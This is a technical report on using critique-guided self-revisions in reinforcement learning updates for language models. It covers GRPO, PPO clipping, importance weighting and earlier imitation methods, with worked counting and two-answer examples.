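# Training on critique-guided self-revisions inside reinforcement learning loops

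## How a revised answer enters a reinforcement learning update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Critique-guided revision improves an answer without changing the weights. A person or another model comments on the first answer, and the model writes a second one given that comment. Several recent training methods combine the two by using the revised answer in the weight update. The aim is for the model to later write answers of that quality on its first attempt, without a critique. This report calls that outcome internalisation.

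The reinforcement learning update assumes that the model wrote its answer in response to the task alone, but the model wrote the revision with the help of a critique. Most of the technical disagreement in this literature is about whether and how to account for this difference.

### One pass through the loop

A small counting problem can illustrate one pass through the loop: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but those counts include the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

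1. The policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers) receives the question and nothing else. This is the original prompt, $x$. The policy writes a draft, $y_0$: 50 + 33 = 83.
2. A verifier compares 83 with the known result and returns a reward of 0.
3. A critic looks at the question and the draft and writes a critique, $c$: the draft counts the multiples of 6 twice. A lazier critic might write only that the answer is wrong.
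4. Question, draft and critique together form the revision prompt, $x'$. The policy reads it and writes a revision, $y_1$: 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.
5. The verifier scores the revision against the original question and returns 1.
6. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights, using the draft, the revision and both rewards.

A model can draft, criticise and revise an answer without any change to its weights. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) set the standard form of this inference-time method, in which one model writes an answer, comments on it under a second prompt and rewrites it under a third, for up to four rounds. Over seven tasks, the rewritten answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average. In mathematics there was almost no gain (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%), because the models rarely detected their own mistakes. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's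 feedback was that everything looked good.

Later results for self-criticism are weaker. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on four benchmarks with up to ten attempts per problem. A model's comments on its own work changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points compared with trying again, while the best outside critic for each model added 9 to 17 points. Any benefit from either kind of criticism lasts for one conversation. In their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish feedback at inference time, which improves a single episode, from feedback in training, which changes the weights and therefore every later answer.

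### From reward to gradient

The weight update takes some algebra. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The average reward on a prompt is the sum, over every possible answer, of the answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can list every possible answer, but since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is itself an average:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

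A handful of answers sampled from the policy is therefore enough for an estimate. Subtracting a fixed reference reward, called the baseline, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage $A$, and the policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more likely. The size of $A$ sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move along that direction or against it.

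Sampling is expensive, so practitioners like to take several update steps on one batch of answers. After the first step the policy has already moved away from the version that wrote them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handle this drift with a ratio, computed at each token (a word or piece of a word):

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

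"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" introduced PPO, which maximises the average of $\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$, typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

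Clipping restricts increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that at $\epsilon = 0.2$ a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. The recipe raises the upper limit to 0.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. This matters for revisions because the step that corrects an answer is often one to which the policy assigned a low probability, such as the subtraction of 16 in the counting problem.

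PPO gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy drafts four answers to the counting problem and only one of them, 67, is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The correct draft gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so the formula rewards the subtraction and the rest of the correct draft equally, including any opening remark about having made a mistake earlier.

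### When every draft fails

Now suppose all four drafts give the wrong answer, 83. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The group also contributes nothing when all four drafts are right, but that does little harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact strength of the signal as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. For a group of eight, that is 0.5 with four correct answers, 0.33 with one and 0 with none.

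All-fail groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ drafts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which is about 66% when $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four, logged while training a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in another 14.5%.

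Their experiments also show that part of the trouble comes from the group average, not the difficulty of the problems. Replacing the average with a fixed baseline, so that a correct answer always counts +1 and a wrong one −1, raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. Doubling the group to eight while keeping the ordinary average gave 81.7%. Anyone who credits revisions with rescuing a run at group size four should first test whether these simpler fixes would have rescued it too.

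The simpler repairs help little on the hardest problems. Making the wrong answer, 83, less likely does not point the policy towards the correct one, 67. Nie and colleagues prove that the expected push from all-fail groups under a fixed baseline is proportional to the gradient of $p$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. In their measurements, the fixed baseline raised the success rate of a single attempt by 11.9 points but the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts by only 2.2, which suggests that it mostly made existing solutions easier to find. *DAPO* instead discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, which raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42 to 50. But *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) points out that filtering cannot create a correct answer where the model has none.

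When every answer in a group fails, a correct one has to come from something other than the policy's unaided sampling. Beliaev starts the model partway through a reference solution and provides less of that solution as training goes on. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes putting up to four correct answers into an all-fail group of eight and keeping at least four failures for contrast. For agents that take many steps, *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) proposes going back to an intermediate point in a failed attempt and trying short alternatives from there.

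A critique can also help bring a correct answer into the update, without a worked solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, which introduces the Critique-GRPO method. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning and found that it failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Given step-by-step critiques of its failures, the model produced a correct revision for 55% of those questions. When told only that its answer was wrong, it did so for 7%. The gap is good evidence that most of the improvement came from the content of the critique and little from the second attempt.

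Adding one correct revision to the group of four failed drafts restores the learning signal. The mean reward rises to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each draft gets −0.2.

Revising failed drafts beats sampling the same number of extra drafts only if a guided attempt is more likely to succeed than an unaided one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses hints taken from reference solutions, but its calculation holds for any kind of help. Let $p$ be the probability that an unaided attempt succeeds, and $s$ the probability that a guided attempt succeeds after all $K$ unaided ones have failed. Then $K$ unaided and $K_g$ guided attempts find at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$, which is higher than for $K+K_g$ unaided attempts exactly when $s >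 p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.3$, four drafts plus four revisions succeed about 77% of the time, and eight drafts about 8%. When the policy critiques its own answers to mathematics problems, the Self-Refine results give reason to doubt that $s$ is much larger than $p$.

### Written under one prompt, trained under another

The policy samples the revision from $\pi(y \mid x')$, where $x'$ is the prompt $x$ plus the draft and the critique. Training aims to improve a different distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, because no critique will be available when the model is used. The same weights produce both distributions.

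Training the revision under the revision prompt is on-policy, because the update changes $\pi(y_1 \mid x')$ and the sample came from $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$. It improves the skill of revising. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally separate this aim from improving first answers. One objective adds up the rewards over all turns, and the other counts only the reward for an answer to the original prompt. They report that ordinary training on the whole exchange improved second answers but barely improved first answers. Phan and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained with a hint in its prompt learns to rely on it. Some of the improvement may still carry over to first answers, since the weights are shared, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

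The alternative is to delete the draft and the critique from the prompt and train the policy to produce $y_1$ from $x$ alone. This targets the goal directly, but it is off-policy. The derivation above weights each term by the probability of sampling that answer under the original prompt, and revisions occur with different frequencies. Suppose the policy subtracts the 16 with probability 0.02 when it sees only the question and 0.9 when it has also read the critique (the numbers are invented). That step then appears in the update 45 times as often as it would with unaided sampling. This higher frequency is the reason for using revisions, but it also biases the update.

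PPO's ratio was designed for samples drawn from the same prompt with weights a few steps out of date. A revision may come from identical weights but a different prompt, and the gap between the two distributions can be far wider. Revisions also change the effect of a baseline. Under on-policy sampling, a constant advantage produces no update on average, because $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers. This gradient generally does not average to zero over revisions, so a constant positive advantage pulls the policy towards imitating them, whether or not they are correct. Weighting each revision $y_1$ by $\pi(y_1 \mid x)/\pi(y_1 \mid x')$, where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is the prompt that produced the revision, removes the bias in principle but can make the estimate extremely noisy.

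No change of weighting fully solves another problem, which is that a revision can contain text that makes sense only alongside the critique, such as an apology for the double count. Worse, the critique may reveal that the answer is 67, in which case the policy can copy the number and earn a reward of 1. Training on that revision under the original prompt teaches the policy to state an answer it has no way to derive.

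### Four choices

The methods built on this loop differ in how they weight revisions, which baseline they subtract, which revisions they keep, and where the critique and the reward come from.

Song and colleagues describe options that range from applying the full importance weight, to clipping it, to omitting it and accepting the bias. Zhang and colleagues instead use weighting to give more influence to tokens to which the policy assigns low probability without the critique, so that it learns faster from correct steps it would rarely have taken.

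When the critic works well, the choice of baseline determines whether the revisions provide a training signal. Suppose four drafts fail and all four revisions succeed. If the algorithm subtracts the revisions' own mean, which is 1, every revision has an advantage of 0 and there is again no signal. Subtracting the mean of all eight answers, as Critique-GRPO would, gives each revision +0.5. Song and colleagues subtract the mean of the drafts, which gives each revision +1 and preserves a signal as long as drafts are still failing.

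Some methods also select which revisions enter the update. Critique-GRPO generates revisions only when every draft has failed, and gives correct ones priority. Phan and colleagues accept a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unaided one. A strict filter keeps bad text out of the update, but it also discards anything the model could learn from failed revisions. Song and colleagues found that training on correct revisions alone did worse than methods with a baseline. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) filters the critiques instead. It keeps a critique if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness, since a revision can succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique.

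The critic may be a person, a stronger model, a weaker one, a fixed rule or the policy itself, and its quality seems to limit every later step. Madaan and colleagues examined cases in which self-refinement had failed and attributed 94% to faulty feedback, which put the error in the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix, and 6% to a faulty revision. A critic's feedback can also become less useful as the policy improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that trains alongside the policy. Its critiques raised rewards more than plain resampling did on the same decoding budget, and the advantage grew late in training. The reward can come from an independent verifier or from the critic. In the model-based version of Critique-GRPO, the critique ends with a verdict that also sets the reward, so a wrong answer earns the full reward if the critic judges it correct.

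## What importance weighting corrects and what it costs

The importance weight of a revision $y$ is $W(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x')$, with $x$ the original prompt and $x'$ the revision prompt. Song and colleagues show why it removes the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[W(y)\,R(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x')\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x')}\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

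The sampling probability cancels, which leaves the average reward of unaided answers. This holds for every draft and critique, and therefore on average over them. Differentiating the numerator gives $\mathbb{E}[W R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, the policy gradient for the original prompt. The denominator stays fixed, even though the same network computes it, because it is the probability with which the sample was drawn.

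The cancellation requires the support condition, which is that $\pi(y \mid x') > 0$ for every answer that the policy could write unaided and that earns a reward. If a critique rules out a solution method, no revision will use that method, and no weight can restore its contribution to the average. In theory the condition holds, because a language model gives every token some positive probability. It fails if the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, and it fails in effect when an answer is so rare under the revision prompt that no batch will contain it.

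### A policy with two answers

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. It gives the right one with probability 0.01 unaided and 0.80 after a critique. The importance weights are then 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 for the right answer and 0.99/0.20 = 4.95 for the wrong one. The revisions are right 80% of the time, but their weighted average reward is 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.01, the success rate of the unaided policy.

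Importance weighting shrinks the gradient in the same way. The policy converts each answer's raw score, called a logit, into a probability, and the right answer's log-probability rises with its logit at a rate of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With the reward as the advantage, the expected gradient on that logit is 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 without weights and 0.0099 with them. The weighted value is 80 times smaller and equals what unaided sampling would give.

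Exact importance weighting therefore gives the same average update as training on drafts. If training on revisions moves the policy faster in expectation, the extra speed comes from the bias that exact weighting would remove.

Exact correction can still reduce noise in the gradient, as it does in this small example. Without a critique, one attempt in a hundred gives a gradient of 0.99 and the others give zero. With weighted revisions, four attempts in five give a gradient of about 0.012. The average is the same, but the variance is about 400 times smaller, which allows larger steps.

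*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that a policy writes with a hint in its prompt. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ unaided and $q$ with the hint, the paper proves that successes have an average importance weight of $p/q$ and failures one of $(1-p)/(1-q)$. When the hint helps, weighting therefore makes successes count for less and failures for more. Failures can even dominate the update. In the two-answer example, subtracting a baseline of 0.8 leaves the expected push at 0.0099, but four fifths of it now comes from wrong revisions. Pushing the wrong answer down is as good as pushing the right one up when there are only two answers, but pushing one down is much less useful when thousands of wrong answers are possible.

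### Long answers

A real answer is a sequence of tokens, and its weight is a product with one factor per token:

$$W(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

Small differences multiply. Assume that the logarithms of the factors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every position, so that a typical token is about 10% more or less likely with the critique than without it. The factors must average 1 under the revision prompt, which fixes the mean of each logarithm at −0.005. Each factor then has an average square of $e^{0.01}$, and over 1,000 tokens

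$$\mathbb{E}[W^2] = \big(e^{0.01}\big)^{1000} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

By a standard rule, $n$ weighted samples are about as informative as $n/\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ samples from the right distribution, so it takes about 22,000 revisions to match one unaided answer. The median weight is 0.007. Roughly one revision in 1,300 has a weight above 148, and these account for half of the average weight. A group of eight will almost never contain one, so most estimates will be far too small and a few will be enormous.

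The rule depends only on the weights, not the rewards, so it can be too pessimistic. In the two-answer example, it rates five revisions as worth about one draft in total, but each was worth about 400 drafts because the large weights all fell on answers with no reward. This rarely happens with long answers, because two correct revisions can differ in hundreds of small wording choices, and each choice changes the weight.

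The independence assumption is also only approximate, and the variance is larger if the factors tend to deviate in the same direction. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of the accumulated log-ratio while training a 4-billion-parameter model and found that it grew with the square root of the position, as independence predicts. In their runs, though, the two distributions shared the same prompt and differed because the weights had changed.

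The assumed spread of 0.1 was too low for a changed prompt. Song and colleagues compared the probabilities of answers with and without feedback in the prompt on AIME 2024 problems. The log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.55 per token and an average of 0.129 per token, or 142 per answer, which implies answers of about 1,100 tokens. The exact weight of a typical revision would be around $e^{-142}$, or $10^{-62}$. Putting the measured spread into the formula above gives a second moment beyond $e^{330}$, so no practical number of samples would make the exact weight usable.

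One response is to keep the two distributions close. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) penalises a new policy when its importance weights relative to the old policy have high variance. When the penalty was strong, the variance stayed low, but the policy changed in such small steps that it never reached the optimum. Revisions have a similar problem, because a critique that barely changes the distribution of answers also barely helps.

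### One weight per answer or one per token

Most training code avoids the product by giving each token only its own factor $r_t$. This keeps the variance low, but it corrects only for how likely each token is given the preceding text, not for how often that text occurs. Suppose a revision of the counting problem opens with "First count the multiples of 6", which the policy writes with probability 0.9 after the critique and 0.02 without it, and everything after that opening is equally likely under both prompts. Token-level weighting gives the opening a weight of 1/45 and the later tokens a weight of 1, even though the policy would reach those later tokens only 1/45 as often without the critique.

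The reward causes a second error. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that token-level weighting evaluates each choice using continuations from the sampling policy. For revisions, the policy wrote those continuations with the critique in view. An opening can therefore receive a high reward because the critique helped the policy finish the solution, even if the policy would have gone wrong later without it.

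*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies the shortcut as a first-order approximation. If each factor is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is tiny, the product is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ as long as there are not too many tokens. For ten tokens with factors of 0.99, the product is 0.904 and the approximation is 0.90. For a thousand such tokens, the product is 0.00004 and the approximation is −9, which is invalid because a weight cannot be negative.

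In ordinary PPO, the approximation is exact at the start of each batch. The policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every ratio is 1, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the token-level gradient then equals the true one. Training on revisions never reaches such a point, because the generation and training prompts differ even before the first step.

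*FlashREINFORCE* also bounds the gap between the token-level objective and the true expected reward. For answers of $T$ tokens, the gap is at most $A_{\max} T^2 \bar\kappa$. Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\bar\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence (the mean log-ratio between two distributions) at each position, averaged over positions. Even if $\bar\kappa$ were only as large as the per-token average that Song and colleagues measured, the bound would exceed 150,000 times $A_{\max}$, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual error may be modest, but there is no theoretical reason to expect that.

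Two methods compromise between using a single factor and using the full product. One, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), takes the geometric mean of all the factors. This keeps the weight moderate but obscures how far off-policy the whole revision is. With the measured average of 0.129 per token, a typical revision would get a weight of 0.88 and look almost on-policy.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead multiply only the factors up to the current token. This gives an unbiased gradient if the advantage depends only on the text so far, and its variance is lower than with the full product. In practice they spread the reward of the finished answer over all its tokens, so the continuation problem remains. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8 over four competition benchmarks, against 55.5 with GSPO and 54.6 with GRPO. Most of that gain depended on clipping limits that widen along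 the answer, since the score was 55.7 with fixed limits.

### Clipping

PPO's clipping can fail to limit the size of an update when the ratio starts far from 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it removes a token's gradient if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.2, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. In the two-answer example, the right answer has a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.0125, and the wrong one has a negative advantage and a ratio of 4.95, so clipping removes neither gradient. The right answer's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.96 on a single batch before its ratio reached 1.2.

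Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the importance weight itself. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced it because PPO's clipping rule was removing some tokens from every update after the first. In the loss given in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), each token contributes $\text{sg}(\hat w_t)\,A \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\hat w_t$ is the clipped weight and $\text{sg}$ means that it is treated as a constant when computing gradients. Every token then keeps some gradient, but clipping the weights biases the gradient estimate.

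With revisions, the size of that bias depends mostly on the clip's lower limit. Song and colleagues set the limits at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets the lower limit to zero, so that a token's weight can fall toward zero as the current policy becomes less likely to write it. The table applies each rule to the two-answer example. It treats each answer as one token, and the last column uses the reward as the advantage.

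| Rule ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | Weight of right answer | Weight of wrong answer | Expected push on right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.0125 | 4.95 | 0.0099 |
| PPO clipping | 0.0125 | 4.95 | 0.0099 |
| Weight limited to 0.8–1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.634 |
| Weight limited to 0–1.2 | 0.0125 | 1.2 | 0.0099 |
| No weight | 1 | 1 | 0.792 |

A floor of 0.8 on the importance weights restores 80% of the unweighted update, so on successful revisions it is nearly the same as no correction. Removing the floor keeps the successes unbiased and limits only the large weights on failures.

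Experimental evidence is mixed on whether to correct at all. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) already applied the weight to hinted answers when every plain attempt had failed. Agrawal and colleagues do so with hints or partial solutions and PPO-style clipping, and report an average gain of 3.9 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, the weighted method still beat plain GRPO, while methods that train with the guidance still in the prompt did worse than plain GRPO. For critiques, however, Song and colleagues found that clipped weights made training less stable than no weights.

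The amount of added text may explain part of the conflict. Agrawal and colleagues argue that variance grows with the length of the guidance, and they recommend the shortest hint that produces any successes. A revision prompt usually contains an entire failed draft as well as the critique. Both groups used token-level weights, so neither experiment tests the exact identity. That identity implies that exact weights do not enlarge the average push, so the gain that Agrawal and colleagues report must come from lower noise, from GRPO's rescaling of rewards, or from the ways the algorithm departs from exact weighting.

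### Dropping the weight

Without any weight, the update is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. This is imitation of the revisions, with the advantage deciding how strongly to copy each one. Song and colleagues compare it to advantage-weighted regression, an older method for learning from recorded behaviour. (Critique-GRPO's weighting departs even further from the exact weight, while another method, ICRL, caps token weights so that words that depend on the critique count for less.)

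If rewards are 0 or 1 and the reward serves as the advantage, the policy learns to reproduce the correct revisions in the proportions in which they occur, which is harmless in principle because all of them are correct. Graded rewards are more of a problem. Suppose 90% of revised essays are decent, with a reward of 0.6, and 10% are excellent, with a reward of 1. Imitation weighted by reward leads to probabilities proportional to 0.9 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 1, so the policy writes a decent essay 84% of the time, whereas maximising reward would mean always writing an excellent one. A baseline that tracks the average reward of the drafts fixes this, because once drafts average more than 0.6, decent essays have a negative advantage and the policy moves away from them.

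In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) consider training without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. They prove that an off-policy update leaves an optimal policy unchanged only if, at that policy, the weights are proportional to the whole-sequence ratio for every sampled answer whose reward differs from the baseline. The theorem covers revisions because it allows any fixed sampling distribution. An update that fails this condition can still push the policy in the right direction. In the essay example with the moving baseline, the push that remains at the optimum is towards the excellent essay.

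Their second route uses a KL penalty instead of weights. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, and at the optimum every answer has the same penalised reward. If the baseline is the group average of penalised rewards, all advantages are then zero, wherever the samples came from. The guarantee that training gets near this optimum requires samples that cover everything the policy might do, and revisions that a critic has steered in one direction are unlikely to provide that coverage. Song and colleagues use neither weights nor a KL penalty, so neither route justifies their method, and its support has to come from experimental results.

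### Pushing down answers the policy would never write

Without the importance weight, failed revisions are more dangerous than successful ones. Suppose a failed revision begins "You are right, I counted the multiples of 6 twice" and then makes a new mistake. Its probability might be one in a million under the original prompt but one in five under the revision prompt. On-policy training would almost never sample this answer, and so would almost never push its probability down. The exact weight keeps the expected push just as small. Without the weight, the expected push is 200,000 times stronger, and it does not weaken as the answer becomes rarer under the original prompt.

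*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows where this leads when rewards are +1 and −1. The unweighted update maximises

$$\sum_{y \in \text{good}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \in \text{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the sampling distribution. The first sum has a maximum, which the policy reaches by copying the good answers. The second part can grow forever, because $-\log \pi(y)$ goes to infinity as $\pi(y)$ goes to zero. The update keeps driving logits downwards long after there is any probability left to remove. All answers share the same network weights, so these pointless changes also damage text that the policy should keep, such as the correct sum 50 + 33 in the middle of the failed revision.

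PPO's clipping gives partial protection, since it drops a token with a negative advantage from the update once the ratio falls below 0.8. *BAPO* (2025) relaxed this lower limit, which let in additional low-probability tokens from bad answers. Performance fell, and the policy lost its variety sooner. Raising the upper limit, which lets in additional low-probability tokens from good answers, improved performance.

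*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a gap in this protection for old samples. After an opening that the current policy almost never writes, the next tokens can be equally likely under both distributions. Their ratios are then 1, so clipping doesn't affect them, and the paper proves that the mismatch in the openings can be arbitrarily large. Revisions fit this pattern well because, after an opening like "You are right", the rest of the sentence is likely under either prompt.

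*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes leaving good answers uncorrected and clipping the whole-answer weight of bad ones to between 0 and 1, as summarised in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The failed revision above would have a weight of 0.000005 and so almost no effect on training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also argues that the usual remedies, such as early stopping, a baseline or a KL penalty, work by partly or fully ignoring bad answers. The baseline of Song and colleagues does this on the hardest problems. When every draft fails, the baseline is 0, and so is the advantage of every failed revision.

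### Theory for off-policy GRPO

Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee for GRPO when the samples come from a distribution $\alpha$ other than the current policy $\pi_k$. For rewards between 0 and 1, any new policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; L_\alpha(\pi) \;-\; 2\,\frac{1-\sigma_\alpha}{\sigma_\alpha}\,\text{TV}(\pi,\alpha) \;-\; 2\,\text{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha)$$

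Here $J$ is the average reward, $L_\alpha$ is the average GRPO advantage with exact whole-answer weights, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the reward under $\alpha$ (the theorem adds a small constant to keep it above zero). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the current one. The right-hand side can be positive only if $\alpha$ is close to both policies and the rewards vary.

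In the experiments, $\alpha$ was a copy of the policy that the system refreshed every ten updates. On grade-school maths, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 50% with these older samples and an unstable 45% with fresh ones. Discarding groups with identical rewards also brought the fresh-sample version to 50%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.5% on AIME 2024 with older samples and 30.2% with fresh ones. On MATH500, it averaged 84.7% with older samples and 85.2% with fresh ones. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same training reward either way, but training ran 1.35 times as fast with older samples because the system copied the weights to the sampling software less often. These results are good evidence that GRPO still works with samples a few updates old.

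The theorem does not require $\alpha$ to be an old copy of the policy, so it also applies to revisions, but there it guarantees almost nothing. In the two-answer example, $\sigma_\alpha$ is 0.4 and the distance between the revisions and the current policy is 0.79, which makes the last term −1.58. The first two terms cannot add up to more than zero for any new policy, so the best available guarantee is that the average reward will not fall by more than 1.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always gave the right answer would gain 0.99. At that distance, the theorem can't be used to distinguish a good update from a bad one, so it does not show that training on revisions fails.

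The clipping rule that Mroueh and colleagues derive may still be useful for revisions. It is centred on the starting ratio $\pi_k(y \mid x)/\alpha(y \mid x)$, whereas PPO's is centred on 1. In the two-answer example, the upper limit on the right answer's ratio would be 0.0125 + 0.2, which lets the answer's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.17 on one batch and restores the limit on the update that PPO's rule loses. In their runs, they replaced the starting ratio with 1 because they found it more stable, which is reasonable when the samples are ten updates old. For a revision with a starting ratio of 0.0125, that replacement would bring back the problem with PPO's rule.

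## Earlier methods that imitate revisions or train the act of revising

Before researchers put revisions into policy-gradient updates, they used them more simply. They fine-tuned a model on good revisions as though these were first answers, or they left the draft in the prompt and used reinforcement learning to make the model better at revising. Neither method requires the importance weight from the previous section, because imitation does not estimate the policy gradient, and a revision is already on-policy when it is trained under the prompt that produced it.

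### Imitating the best revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A model writes a draft, a person criticises it, and a model writes several revisions. A scoring rule picks the best revision, and fine-tuning then makes it more likely given the original prompt alone.

The derivation starts from an ideal distribution $p^*(y \mid x)$, proportional to $\exp(\beta R(x,y))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for high rewards. A policy that imitated samples from $p^*$ would come to match it. Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly, so ILF takes revisions from $q$, the distribution that results from drafting, criticising and revising, and in principle weights each one:

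$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The numerator here is the ideal distribution rather than the unaided policy used in $W(y)$, so exact weighting would not cancel the benefit of the critique. But nobody can compute $q$ either, because it sums over every possible draft and critique. Scheurer and colleagues assume that $q$ is the same for all revisions and let $\beta$ grow without limit, which gives all the weight to the best revision in the sample.

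The assumption about $q$ has little effect when rewards are graded, since $\exp(\beta R)$ eventually outweighs any difference in $q$. It matters when revisions have equal rewards, as programs that pass all their tests do. Exact weighting would give more weight to the passing programs that the reviser seldom writes, but picking one at random reproduces how often the reviser writes each of them.

In the main experiment, people wrote critiques naming the most important flaw in each summary of 5,000 Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 had written the summaries. It also wrote five revisions of each and chose among them by estimating whether each revision incorporated the critique. Human raters preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time. They preferred the longest revision 65% of the time, so either the model was weak at choosing revisions or the raters liked length.

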